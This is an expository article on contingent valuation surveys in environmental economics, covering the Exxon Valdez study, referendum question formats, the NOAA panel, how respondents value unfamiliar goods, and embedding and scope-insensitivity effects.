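# Contingent valuation of unfamiliar goods: embedding, scope insensitivity and protest answers

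## How a contingent valuation survey works

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay, or accept, for a described change in a good that has no market, such as clean air over a city, an undamaged stretch of coast or the survival of a species. An interviewer describes the change, how it would come about and who would pay for it, and then asks a question about money. The answers are contingent on that description, hence the name. Von Ciriacy-Wantrup introduced the idea in 1947 and Davis first applied it in 1963, to outdoor recreation, according to *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis and the environment.

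### Why economists ask

Many environmental goods are public goods, which means that nobody can stop others from enjoying them and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for everyone else. Sellers cannot charge for these goods, so there are no purchases from which to estimate their value. Governments still need a value to decide how much to spend on them, and courts sometimes need one to decide what a polluter owes for destroying them.

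Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, sorted the losses from an oil spill by how hard they are to measure. Fishermen lose catch, which has a market price. Hotels lose income, which can be measured against a normal season's. Boaters and anglers pay nothing for the water itself, but economists can infer something about its value from the time and money they spend to reach it. People who will never visit the affected area may still care that it exists. Economists call what these people lose nonuse value, or passive-use value, and the panel could find no "behavioral trails" leading to it. A survey is the only known way to estimate this value, so there is nothing outside the survey to check the estimate against.

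The figure has an exact meaning in theory. Let v(M, Q) stand for a person's welfare with income M and an amount Q of the good. For an improvement from Q₀ to Q₁, willingness to pay (WTP) is the sum that satisfies

v(M − WTP, Q₁) = v(M, Q₀),

the most the person would give up to obtain the change and be no worse off. For a loss from Q₁ to Q₀, willingness to accept (WTA) satisfies

v(M + WTA, Q₀) = v(M, Q₁),

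the least the person would take as compensation and be no worse off. A person's income caps WTP, while nothing caps WTA. Which of them applies depends on who holds the right to the good. If the public was entitled to a clean bay, the polluter owes it compensation, and Arrow and colleagues agreed that WTA is the correct measure for damage already done. Virtually all surveys up to that time nevertheless asked what people would pay to prevent a similar accident in future. Researchers feared unrealistically high answers to the compensation question, and respondents tend to find it implausible in any case, since they do not believe that a public bay is theirs to sell. WTP should be the smaller of the two sums, so the substitution errs on the low side.

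### One questionnaire in order

The best-known questionnaire concerns the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that struck Bligh Reef on 24 March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. The State of Alaska, preparing to sue, paid for a survey of American households. In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) explain the purpose of each part of the questionnaire and how they developed it over 18 months, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers questioned 1,043 people at home for about 40 minutes each, and 75% of the eligible households they approached took part.

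The interview opened with general questions about public spending and environmental accidents, before the respondent knew that the survey was about the spill. The interviewer then described the good, using maps and photographs of the Sound, the shipping lane and the oiled shores. A card listed the bird species that suffered most, with the number of bodies found and the size of each population. For murres, it gave 16,600 dead out of about 350,000 in the area. The interviewer explained that the spill had actually killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no species faced extinction and that scientists expected the populations to recover within three to five years. The researchers left out pictures of oiled birds. When two versions of the text seemed equally defensible, they chose the one more likely to produce a lower valuation.

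Next the interviewer presented the policy. Two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, after which all tankers would need double hulls. The escorts would help prevent an accident and, if one happened, would keep the oil from spreading. The interviewer also told respondents that the plan would not protect any other coast. This matters because a respondent who treats Prince William Sound as representing all oil spills is valuing something other than this plan.

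Households would pay a one-time federal tax, and the oil companies would also pay a one-time tax. The researchers had also tested payment through higher oil prices, which respondents found plausible. But Iraq had just invaded Kuwait, and the researchers feared that unstable petrol prices would distort the answers for reasons unrelated to the value of protecting the Sound. In two pilots, respondents were willing to pay no more through the tax than through higher oil prices. A single payment also strains the household budget more than instalments would, which further lowers the amount people say they would pay.

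Just before the value question, the interviewer read out reasons that other people had given for voting against the program: it protects only one area, the money could go to more important things, the household cannot afford it. The interviewer then asked whether the respondent would vote for the program at a stated cost, which was randomly set at $10, $30, $60 or $120. Those who voted for it were then asked about a higher cost, and the others about a lower one.

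Follow-up questions took up the rest of the interview. Interviewers asked respondents why they had voted as they did, how much damage they thought another spill would do, and whether they thought the escort ships would work. Respondents could change their vote at the end, and they also guessed who had ordered the survey (42% named Exxon or the oil companies). Many doubted that the ships would prevent all of the damage, so they had voted on the plan as they expected it to work, not as the card described it. When Carson and colleagues adjusted statistically for that doubt, median WTP rose from $30 to $42.

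### Open-ended and referendum questions

The Alaska survey used a referendum question, also called dichotomous choice, in which respondents say yes or no to one stated cost. In the older open-ended format, they state the most they would pay. The OECD chapter illustrates both formats with wording from a British survey on the landscape around Stonehenge. In the open-ended version, the interviewer asks for the most the respondent would pay every year, through higher taxes, for the improvements just described. In the referendum version, the interviewer asks whether the respondent would pay £5 a year, and the amount varies at random across the sample.

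An open-ended question gives the researcher a figure for each person and gives the respondent no hint about what a suitable figure might be. It also produces many refusals, zeros and implausible sums, because people rarely have to name the most they would pay for anything, least of all for something they have never thought of as having a price. Arrow and colleagues added a strategic objection: a respondent who cares about the cause can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it. In theory, a single yes-or-no vote removes this temptation. If the government can compel everyone to pay once the measure passes, respondents do best by voting according to whether they think the program is worth the stated cost.

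The second vote in the Alaska format weakens that logic. Someone who accepted $30 and is then asked about $60 may suspect waste, and someone who refused $30 and is then asked about $10 may suspect a shoddier program. Such suspicions lead both to vote "no" more often than their real values warrant, which lowers the estimate. Carson and colleagues accepted this bias because the second vote narrows the range of possible values for each respondent, making the estimate much more precise.

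Referendum questions also introduce bias. The OECD chapter reports that they gave substantially larger values than comparable open-ended questions. Some respondents say yes because they are embarrassed to say no. Researchers have also tried bidding games, where the interviewer raises or lowers the sum until the respondent's answer changes, and payment cards, where the respondent picks a sum from a printed list. In bidding games, the opening sum influences the result, and the method has mostly fallen out of use. Payment cards are less vulnerable to this kind of influence, though the range of sums on the card can still affect the answer.

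The open-ended form can work when people know the trade-off from experience. In a 2002 study described in the OECD chapter, Mourato and Smith asked 214 slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon what yearly payment they would need to convert a hectare to agroforestry. They reminded the farmers that other suppliers were competing for the money. The mean answer was $138. In field trials, the actual difference in returns over the first two years was $144.

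### From votes to a sum of money

A yes to $60 shows only that the respondent's WTP is at least $60. To get a figure for the population, the analyst looks at how support falls as the cost t rises and fits a curve to it. A common choice is the logistic curve:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − bt)))

Here a sets the level of support when the program is free, and b sets how fast support falls with each extra dollar of cost. Rearranging the formula gives the logarithm of the odds of a yes vote as a − bt. This is a straight line, so two points are enough to illustrate the calculation. Suppose 73% of those facing a cost of $50 vote yes, and 12% of those facing $200. The odds are 73 to 27 and 12 to 88, and their natural logarithms are about 1 and −2. The line falls by 3 over $150, so b = 0.02, and a = 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2. With more than two costs, generally no line fits every point, so the analyst picks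 the a and b that make the observed votes most probable.

The median willingness to pay is the cost t at which half of respondents vote yes. At that cost the log-odds of a yes vote, a − bt, are zero, so t = a/b. In the example that is 2/0.02, or $100, although no respondent named an amount. The mean also depends on how the analyst treats people who would vote no even at zero cost. The curve puts only 88% in favour at zero cost, which implies that the other 12% would want money to put up with the program. If the analyst counts their willingness to pay as zero instead, the mean is ln(1 + exp(a))/b, about $106.

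Real votes are less tidy. These are the answers to the first vote in the Alaska survey:

| One-time tax | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Support falls with cost, as it should, but hardly at all between $30 and $60. Carson and colleagues counted the unsure as votes against, added the second votes and fitted a different type of curve, the Weibull, which allows for a long tail of high values. It gave a median of $30 and a mean of $97. They also calculated a mean without assuming a curve. Each respondent's two votes place their WTP in an interval, and the calculation uses the lowest value in that interval. The 29% whose WTP lay below $5 therefore count as zero, and the 9% who would pay more than $250 count as $250. The resulting mean of $53.60, about two-fifths of which comes from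 the top 9%, is a lower bound on the mean of any distribution that fits the votes.

The total depends heavily on which statistic is used. The study's headline figure, $2.8 billion, is the median multiplied by the number of English-speaking households in the United States. Using the lower bound on the mean would have given $4.87 billion, and using the mean of a refined Weibull curve would have given $7.19 billion. The median determines the result of a majority vote, but adding up losses across all households strictly requires the mean.

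### How the method reached the courts

These totals became important because of American law. Under the Superfund statute of 1980, federal and state officials act as trustees for natural resources and can claim damages from whoever releases oil or hazardous substances. The Department of the Interior's 1986 rules set those damages at restoration cost or lost use value, whichever was less, and ranked market prices above other evidence of use value. Under these rules, a fur seal was worth $15, the market price of its pelt.

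Ten states, several environmental groups and a number of companies challenged the rules from opposite sides. In *State of Ohio v. United States Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court struck down the "lesser of" rule and the ranking, and it told the department to stop excluding existence value and option value (the value of keeping a later use possible). The companies had argued that contingent valuation was speculative and prone to overstatement. The court answered that better questions could guard against overstatement and upheld the method as a "best available procedure". An assessment that followed the department's rules would also stand in court unless the polluter could rebut it. However, the judges were reviewing a regulation and had no survey result to examine. The companies had also complained that nobody had ever used the method to assess damages to a natural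 resource.

The *Exxon Valdez* had run aground that year. Alaska's survey team delivered its report, *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (1992), to the state's Attorney General. No court ruled on the $2.8 billion estimate. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion in damages and restitution, after spending more than $2 billion on response and restoration.

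Exxon had meanwhile hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute, a contract research organisation in North Carolina, to examine the method itself. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) examined whether stated values rise with the size of the harm and whether open-ended and referendum questions give the same answer. They also examined how far an estimate depends on the highest costs put to respondents, because some people say yes however large the sum. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, wrote in a foreword to the 2010 edition that Exxon neither chose the topics nor influenced the work, and that the team kept its tests simple because a judge or jury might have to follow them. Exxon held the copyright. Interested parties had therefore funded both bodies of evidence, since the plaintiff paid for the showcase study and the defendant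 paid for the experiments most damaging to the method.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing damage under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Its general counsel, Thomas Campbell, formed a panel to assess contingent valuation. Two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, led the panel, which also included three more economists and the survey researcher Howard Schuman. In January 1993 the panel recommended random samples with few refusals, in-person interviews where possible, and careful pretesting. Respondents should state their willingness to pay (WTP) by voting in a referendum format, with an explicit option not to answer. They should first hear about substitutes for the damaged resource and other uses for their money, and should explain their vote afterwards. When in doubt, designers should choose the option that tends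 to lower the estimate. The burden of proof lay with the designers, who had to show, among other things, that answers responded adequately to the scope of the damage.

The panel concluded that surveys meeting these conditions could give estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". It still expected hypothetical questions to overstate WTP and saw no mechanical way to correct for this. The panel recommended designs that lean towards low estimates, but it also recommended referendum questions, which later comparisons found to give higher values.

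### Use in official appraisal

Litigation turned out to be a small part of the method's use. After the spill, the Coast Guard set up an escort and response program much like the one in the Alaska questionnaire, and its regulatory assessment counted avoiding damages on the scale of Exxon's settlement as the benefit. According to the OECD, by about 2017 governments routinely used stated preference research (contingent valuation and related survey methods) in policy. The British government had commissioned general guidelines for its use and separate ones for the cultural sector. A 2011 bibliography already listed more than 7,500 contingent valuation studies from over 130 countries, and online surveys have since made the work much cheaper than the home interviews the NOAA panel preferred. The more recent *Contemporary guidance for stated preference studies* covers health as well as the environment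 and is intended to be more comprehensive than the panel's advice.

Economists continued to disagree about contingent valuation after governments accepted it. Jerry Hausman, who had edited the papers of an Exxon-sponsored conference on the method in 1993, called it "hopeless" in 2012 and wrote that respondents "invent their answers on the fly".

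## What makes a good unfamiliar, and why that matters

Hausman's complaint that respondents invent their answers is more plausible for some goods than for others. A shopper asked about strawberries can recall what a box cost last week, but a Norwegian asked about a coral reef several hundred metres under the sea has no such memory. Economists would call the reef an unfamiliar good, but "unfamiliar" covers three different gaps in a person's experience.

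A good may be unfamiliar because people don't know what it is, what condition it is in or what threatens it. They may know it well but never have paid for it, as with a river that runs through their town. They may also never have weighed it against money, by considering how much of everything else they would give up to have more of it.

These gaps often occur together, but they can also occur separately. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, points out that insurance bundles medical services, so most treatments have no market price. Patients therefore pay for treatments through their premiums without weighing any single treatment against its cost. By contrast, the Peruvian farmers in the agroforestry study had probably never sold a promise to convert their land, but they compared the returns from different uses of it as part of their work.

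### Strawberries, deer permits, rivers and coral

Kevin Boyle's foreword to the monograph by Desvousges and colleagues describes two early studies that compared stated sums with what people paid in cash. Dickie, Fisher and Gerking sold strawberries in a field experiment in 1987 and found no significant difference between the survey estimate and the cash sales. In 1986, Heberlein and Bishop reported three experiments with permits to hunt deer in an area of central Wisconsin. Such permits do not normally trade in a market. The survey estimate was 25% too high in one experiment and 33% too high in another, and the third showed no error.

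The hunters knew deer hunting, and Boyle thinks they had probably often chosen when and where to hunt at different costs to themselves, but they had no market in permits. Unfamiliarity with paying may therefore add an error of up to roughly a third when people know the good and have weighed it against money, though three experiments on one good are weak evidence for any general figure. A 1986 review by Cummings, Brookshire and Schulze had suggested that contingent valuation might come within 50% of the true value in either direction. Boyle warns that errors could be larger for goods that people neither use nor buy.

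National water quality is at least partly an unfamiliar good. Mitchell and Carson asked Americans to value controlling freshwater pollution across the whole country. Most people know some lake or river, but few know the state of all of them. They pay for cleaner water through taxes and water bills, but no bill lists a price for it. Boyle concludes that nobody can infer the accuracy of the national estimate from the experiments on strawberries and permits.

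Cold-water coral is even less familiar. It mostly lives more than 200 metres down and grows less than 25 millimetres a year, so a reef smashed by a trawl will not recover within any period that matters to people now alive. Aanesen, Armstrong and colleagues write in *Willingness to pay for unfamiliar public goods* that most discoveries of the coral off Norway are recent and that many citizens have never heard of it. Fewer than 5% had, according to Hakai Magazine's *Valuing the Unknown*, yet after a 15-minute presentation Norwegians were willing to pay €280 on average to protect it.

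| Good | Knows the object | Has paid for it | Has weighed it against money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wisconsin deer permit | Yes | Rarely | Yes, when planning trips |
| National water quality | Partly | Only through taxes and bills | Rarely |
| Cold-water coral | Rarely | No | No |

*Effects of Experience, Knowledge and Signals on Willingness to Pay* (LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2014) gives some of the background to the coral figure. It used 397 face-to-face interviews with Norwegian households. The survey was a choice experiment, a relative of contingent valuation in which respondents choose repeatedly between policies that differ in several features and in cost. Each respondent completed 12 choice cards. The policies differed in the size of the protected area, whether fishing or oil companies wanted the site, whether the reefs were important fish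 habitat, and the yearly household tax, which went up to 1,000 kroner ($165).

Fish habitat mattered most to respondents. Households would pay an estimated 1,572 kroner a year for the protected reefs to be important to fish, but only 242 kroner to expand the protected area from 2,445 to 10,000 square kilometres. The estimate for expanding it to 5,000 square kilometres was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Respondents seem to have valued the unfamiliar reefs largely for their importance to fish, which were familiar. The habitat estimate is well above the highest tax on any card, so nobody agreed to pay that much and the figure depends on the statistical model.

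Facts can teach respondents about the good, and a described tax gives them a way to pay for it, but neither gives them practice in weighing coral against money. How serious this is depends on where people's values come from.

### Retrieved or constructed

When we define WTP in terms of v(M, Q), we assume that people can already rank combinations of income and the good before the interview, so the questionnaire only has to elicit that ranking. Lienhoop and MacMillan, in *Environmental Values*, describe the easy case, in which a respondent who knows the good retrieves a preference from an existing set and compares it with the household budget. Contingent valuation is mostly used for goods where it is doubtful that respondents can do this.

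The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff named two opposing views of people's preferences, which Schwarz (1994) applies to contingent valuation in *Cognition, Communication, and Survey Measurement*. Under a "philosophy of articulated values", people hold well-formed preferences on nearly any topic and report them when asked. Under a "philosophy of basic values", they hold well-defined values only on a few familiar and important topics. On other topics, they work out a preference during the interview from whatever information is on their minds. Schwarz considers the second view a better account of how people answer survey questions. Some economists have called the first a caricature of their theory, but he thinks critics still judge surveys by it.

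In one of his examples, he and his colleagues asked people how successful they had been in life, from "not at all" to "extremely" successful. When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number below the midpoint. When it ran from −5 to 5, with the same words and number of points, 13% did. Respondents took 0 on the first scale to mean a lack of outstanding achievements and −5 on the second to mean outright failure. If the numbers on a scale can change how people understand a question about their own lives, the wording of a question about coral could affect their understanding at least as much.

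A researcher who believes in articulated values will treat any effect of the questionnaire as a defect and revise it until it no longer affects the answers, while one who believes in basic values expects such effects and tries to help respondents by directing their attention to relevant facts and offering a sensible frame of reference. Opinion pollsters generally want respondents to rely on what they knew beforehand, since the rest of the population has not read the questionnaire. In a contingent valuation survey, respondents who do this may value something other than the good described. Schwarz observes that the most carefully developed surveys follow the basic-values approach in practice, even where their designers disclaim it.

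The Norwegians who sat through the coral presentation were no longer representative of those who had not. LaRiviere and colleagues compare the procedure to giving consumers a free sample and then estimating demand for the product. They defend it on the grounds that governments often use such surveys to prepare a ballot, and voters usually inform themselves before voting, so the value held by an informed public may be the one that matters.

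### Respondents thinking aloud

Another way to find out whether people retrieve or construct a value is to listen to them while they answer. Schkade and Payne (1994), in *How People Respond to Contingent Valuation Questions*, did this with verbal protocol analysis, a technique from psychology. Respondents said aloud whatever went through their minds as they decided what they would pay for a regulation to protect waterfowl, and the researchers analysed the considerations they voiced.

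Some respondents thought about the cost of solving the problem and what a fair share of it would be. Others used the question to show concern for a much wider range of environmental issues, which is closer to expressing an attitude than to pricing a good. Schkade and Payne concluded that respondents seemed to build their values from a variety of such considerations when asked, rather than report values they already had. They saw this as consistent with more than two decades of research on decision making.

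Asking people to think aloud makes constructed values easier to detect than remembered ones, because people who reason towards a number have more to say than people who retrieve one from memory. Talking aloud may also prompt people to look for reasons. But answers based on a fair share of the cost are still a serious difficulty for the standard interpretation. Someone who offers a fair share for waterfowl is reporting what they think the program might cost and how many others will contribute, so their sum could stay the same if they cared twice as much about the birds.

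### Knowledge, experience and stated value

If familiarity makes values firmer, people who know a good better should give more predictable answers. LaRiviere and colleagues tested this by comparing the coral survey with another choice experiment, which involved 558 visitors to beaches in Northern Ireland. The visitors chose between beaches with different levels of marine life, health risk and litter, at an extra travel cost of up to £9 a visit. Their experience was measured by the number of beach visits they had made in the past year. Since nobody visits deep-sea coral, the Norwegian survey measured knowledge instead, with an eight-question quiz on topics such as what corals eat and what threatens them.

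The statistical model separates the level of a value from the predictability of the choices. It gives option j the utility

U_j = σβ′x_j + ε_j

where x_j lists the option's features and its cost, β holds the weight of each, and ε_j is the part of the choice that the analyst cannot explain. The number σ, called the scale, sets how strongly choices follow the features. If one of two options is better by 1 unit of β′x, a person with a scale of 1 chooses it 73% of the time. WTP for a feature is its weight divided by the weight of cost, with the sign reversed. The scale cancels out of that ratio, so people can become more predictable without being willing to pay more.

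In these surveys, both were higher among people with more experience or knowledge of the good. Frequent beach visitors had a scale about 9% higher than occasional ones, which would raise the 73% to 75%. Norwegians who scored above the mean on the quiz had a scale about 55% higher than the rest, which would raise the same 73% to 82%. Frequent visitors would pay £26.46 a visit for the best set of improvements, and occasional visitors £12.82. For the best coral policy, high scorers would pay 3,121 kroner a year ($530) and low scorers 1,109 kroner ($188).

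LaRiviere and colleagues stress that these comparisons do not show cause and effect. People who like beaches go to them more often. In Norway, respondents took the quiz after the presentation, and since so few had heard of the coral, a high score may largely reflect who paid attention. The size of the sums is also uncertain because all four totals are higher than any cost on the cards. Much of the gap between the groups also comes from their response to cost. By the model's coefficients, an extra pound deterred frequent visitors only about 40% as much as occasional ones, and an extra krone deterred high scorers about 60% as much as low scorers. These differences could reflect higher incomes or less attention to the price as easily as a stronger preference for clean beaches or coral.

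The same survey included an experiment in which a random half of the respondents learned their quiz score before seeing the choice cards. The message contained no new facts about coral. It made no significant difference among low scorers. Among those with seven or eight correct answers, estimated WTP for extending protection to 5,000 square kilometres went from −854 kroner without the message to 508 kroner with it (−$142 to $85). For 10,000 square kilometres, it went from −263 to 776 kroner (−$44 to $129). The message did not make their choices significantly more predictable, although the standard errors around their WTP fell by roughly half.

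The size of this effect is uncertain. The estimates for people who did not learn their score are negative, but their margins of error are so wide that neither differs reliably from zero. The working paper reports an increase of $150 to $200, while the published version, *The value of familiarity*, reports $85 to $129. The published figures match the working paper's estimates for high scorers who learned their score, which suggests that the published increase is measured from zero.

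Several explanations fit, and the experiment cannot separate them. In LaRiviere and colleagues' model, people dislike risk and are unsure how much a reserve is worth to them. Learning that they are well informed removes some of the doubt, so they will pay more. On this account, the message lets people act on a value they already had. But the message may also have given the high scorers a new motive, by making them feel like connoisseurs or feel that people who understand the problem have a duty to help.

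In *The effects of experience on preferences*, Czajkowski, Hanley and Lariviere (2014) start from a model of Bayesian updating, in which consumers begin with a vague idea of how much they like a good and revise it with each encounter. They also found strong evidence that experience makes choices more predictable, and weaker evidence that it makes people more alike in how predictable they are.

Cameron and Englin (1997), in *Respondent experience and contingent valuation of environmental goods*, modelled experience and WTP jointly, in three statistical versions, using data from a survey about acid rain. People with more experience had a smaller variance around their predicted WTP. WTP also jumped as experience rose from zero. The jump may mean that a first encounter gives people something to value, or only that those who never go near a resource care less about it. Cameron and Englin also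 used their model to calculate what WTP would be if everyone had a chosen amount of experience. An analyst who standardises answers in this way must decide how much experience the public ought to have had.

### A noisy report or no value at all

Greater predictability among experienced people fits the idea that everyone has a value and that beginners report it badly. It fits equally well with the idea that beginners have no value and that experience creates one. To see what would separate these, write a person's answer as

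answer = v + b + e

where v is the value the person held before the interview, b is the shift that the questionnaire produces, and e is random error that averages zero across people.

If v exists and b is small, the average answer may be accurate even when individual answers are not. If e has a standard deviation of $60, it adds a standard error of only $3 to the mean of 400 answers, since 60/√400 = 3. If v does not exist, the answers consist of b and e, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the questionnaire's effect.

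The spread of the answers therefore cannot show whether respondents value the good. A respondent who offers $20 as a fair share for every good cause will give the same answer each time, even though it reflects no value for waterfowl in particular. Someone else may care a great deal about waterfowl and still name very different sums from month to month, because they have never had to put a dollar figure on that concern.

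A better test would give the same people two quite different questionnaires, far enough apart in time that they cannot repeat their first answers. The average may shift between the two, since b has changed. If people hold values of their own, those who gave high sums the first time should tend to do so again. But rich or generous people would do that for any cause, so the test needs at least two goods. It should check whether the people who offered more for coral than for beaches in one questionnaire also do so in the other.

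A second test is whether people can resolve contradictions in their answers. In Baron's example, someone considers a medical treatment worth either $50 or two hours of their time, which implies that they value an hour at about $25. If the same person has also valued an hour at $5, their answers conflict. Practitioners of multiattribute analysis, in which people trade several features of a decision against each other, claim that respondents can remove such conflicts by thinking about them. The person had a standard for correcting their answers if they recognise one of the three as a mistake and keep to the correction, but probably did not if they will change whichever answer the interviewer questions.

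Baron takes a position between the two views. He argues that people have ultimate standards for judging how the world goes, such as a concern for the lives of wild animals, but often lack the information to apply them. People asked about an oil spill do not know what it does to sea otters, so they guess or use rules of thumb. They come up with the sum when asked, although they already had the concern behind it. He expects the lack of information to be manageable when people judge their own health. It is much greater for oil spills and coral, and better information would let people reach a sum only if their underlying concern is definite enough to imply one. If it is, two groups with the same full information but different questionnaires should give similar answers. If their answers still differ widely, people may care about the coral without valuing it at any particular amount.

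## Embedding: one good valued alone and as part of a package

Economists use the term "embedding effect" when people value a good differently on its own than as part of, or after, a larger package. For example, a person may be willing to pay one sum for a nature reserve when it is the only proposal, and a much smaller sum after hearing about a plan for all the country's reserves, even if both questionnaires describe the reserve in exactly the same words.

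Economists knew about the embedding effect before anyone used it against contingent valuation. In 1981 Randall, Hoehn and Tolley reported that people valued cleaner air at the Grand Canyon less when it came third in a series of air-quality improvements than when it was the only one. They attributed this to limited household budgets and substitution, meaning that one improvement partly takes the place of another. In 1992 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch reported a very large effect and rejected that explanation.

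### Three groups, three starting points

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, questioned three groups of people in a short telephone survey. The first group named a sum for better environmental services. These respondents then said how much of the total they would allot to disaster preparedness, and how much to rescue equipment and personnel. The second group started with disaster preparedness and then allotted part of that sum to equipment and personnel. The third group valued only the equipment and personnel. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reprints the results:

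| Good | Group 1 (66 people) | Group 2 (78 people) | Group 3 (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | mean $135.91, median $50 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | mean $29.06, median $10 | mean $151.60, median $50 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | mean $14.12, median $1 | mean $74.65, median $16 | mean $122.64, median $25 |

The mean for rescue equipment was almost nine times as high when people valued it alone as when they valued it last on the list. If a government could improve its rescue services for $50 a household, the plan would be well worth the money based on the means from Groups 2 and 3, but a waste based on the mean from Group 1. Yet when each good came first, the mean for the broadest good ($135.91) was about the same as for the narrowest ($122.64).

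In both Group 1 and Group 2, the mean sum for rescue equipment was 49% of the mean sum for disaster preparedness, although the sums themselves differed by a factor of five between the groups. People may have had a fairly settled idea of the share that equipment deserved, but not of the total. However, the corresponding shares based on medians were 10% and 32%, so the match between the means could be a coincidence.

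### Position, parts and amounts

"Embedding" soon came to mean several things. Kahneman and Knetsch illustrated it with an earlier finding that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area of the province. That finding compares different amounts of a good, whereas the most striking figures in the telephone survey come from moving the same good down a list. Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, counts two different embedding effects in that survey alone. Carson and Mitchell (1995), in *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, call the term "ill-defined" because economic theory predicts some of the results it covers but not others.

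To sort them out, Carson and Mitchell use a layout with three equivalent samples and three goods, where B is part of A and C is part of B. One sample values A, then B, then C. Another values B and then C, and the last values only C. The telephone survey had the same structure, with environmental services as A, disaster preparedness as B and rescue equipment as C. Let C₃ stand for the value of C in the sample that reaches it third, C₁ for its value in the sample that starts with it, and so on. The predictions are then:

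| Comparison | Prediction | Means in the telephone survey |
|---|---|---|
| The same good in different positions | B₂ ≤ B₁ and C₃ ≤ C₂ ≤ C₁ | 29 < 152 and 14 < 75 < 123 |
| A whole and its parts, valued in turn by the same people | A₁ ≥ B₂ ≥ C₃ and B₁ ≥ C₂ | 136 > 29 > 14 and 152 > 75 |
| A whole and its parts, each valued first by different people | A₁ ≥ B₁ ≥ C₁ | 136 < 152 > 123 |

The prediction about position assumes that people are willing to pay more for these goods when they have more money, so that spending on one good lowers what they will offer for the next. It also assumes that the goods are substitutes. If they are complements, such as a hiking trail and the road that leads to it, providing one can raise the value of the other. The remaining predictions assume only that adding a part never makes the package worse.

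A whole and its parts can also differ in amount. For example, A could be ten lakes and B two of them. When respondents in separate samples state nearly the same value for both, economists call this scope insensitivity. None of the predictions specifies how large the difference should be.

By these rules, the drop from $122.64 to $14.12 and the order of the sums within each group are both consistent with theory. The order within each group is weak support, however, because people were dividing up a total, which no share can exceed. Only the comparison between separate samples went against the prediction, because disaster preparedness received a higher mean than the environmental services that supposedly included it.

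### Two similar lakes

The amount a person would pay for a good should depend on where it comes in a sequence. Suppose two polluted lakes lie equally close to a town, and a resident would pay $60 to have either one cleaned if the other stayed dirty. One clean lake gives her somewhere to swim, and a second only adds some variety, so she would pay $90 for both. Once the first lake is clean, the second is worth $90 − $60 = $30 to her. Either lake is therefore worth $60 to her if it comes first and $30 if it comes second, although neither the lakes nor her tastes have changed.

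The total is $90 in either order, but an analyst who ran a separate survey for each lake and added the results would get $120. Governments can easily make this mistake when each agency evaluates its own project as if it were the only one. If each lake costs $40 per household to clean, each project passes when judged alone, but cleaning both leaves the resident only $10 better off, compared with $20 for cleaning just one.

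An allotment question of the kind Kahneman and Knetsch used produces another figure. If the interviewer asks the resident to divide her $90 between the lakes, she will probably put $45 on each. So $60, $45 and $30 are all sensible values for the same lake, each given in response to a different question.

Carson, Flores and Hanemann (1993), in *On the Creation and Destruction of Public Goods*, prove the general result. With two public goods, imagine for a moment that people could buy them at prices p₁ and p₂. If their welfare stays constant, small changes in price alter the quantities they choose as follows:

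dq₁ = −a·dp₁ + c·dp₂

dq₂ = c·dp₁ − b·dp₂

Here a and b are positive because people buy less of a good when its price rises, and c is positive because the goods are substitutes. Consumer theory also requires ab to be larger than c². In reality the government sets the quantities, so the question is what a person would pay for a little more of good 1 after the government provides more of good 2. Setting dq₁ = 0 and solving gives

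dp₁ = −c·dq₂ / (ab − c²),

which is negative. More of good 2 therefore lowers what the person would pay for an additional unit of good 1. The proof extends to any number of goods if every pair are substitutes, and it sets no lower limit above zero: a good placed far enough down a sequence can be worth almost nothing.

Compensation for losses moves in the opposite direction. If both lakes start clean and a factory pollutes one, the resident loses $30 worth of variety. If a second factory then pollutes the other, she loses her last place to swim, which is worth $60. (This ignores the effect of the compensation on her wealth.) The later a loss comes in a series, the higher her WTA.

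### The argument against the method, step by step

Randall and Hoehn (1993), in *Embedding Effects in Contingent Valuation*, consider Kahneman and Knetsch's case a loose collection of conjectures and rebuild it as a formal argument:

1. A valid measure does not vary with irrelevant conditions.
2. Values from contingent valuation vary with the structure of embedding, that is, with what else is on offer and in what order.
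3. The structure of embedding is irrelevant to economic value.

If all of these hold, contingent valuation is not a valid measure. Randall and Hoehn accept the first as a definition and grant that at least some embedding effects are real. Kahneman and Knetsch do not state the third outright, but the conclusion requires it. Diamond and Hausman came close to stating it in 1994, when they wrote that if a question reveals a true valuation, "it should not matter whether the question is asked by ..." (quoted in Carson).

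The lakes show that the third premise is false as it stands, because what the resident would gain from cleaning one lake depends on whether the other is already clean. But a narrower claim in Diamond and Hausman's remark still holds, that the order in which an interviewer mentions goods should not affect their value. Suppose the interviewer tells the resident to forget the lake they have just discussed and to imagine that the government will clean only this one. She should now answer $60 wherever the question comes in the interview, because nobody has offered her both lakes. In practice, the order in which the interviewer mentions goods is hard to separate from the order in which the government provides them, because respondents generally do not forget what they have just heard.

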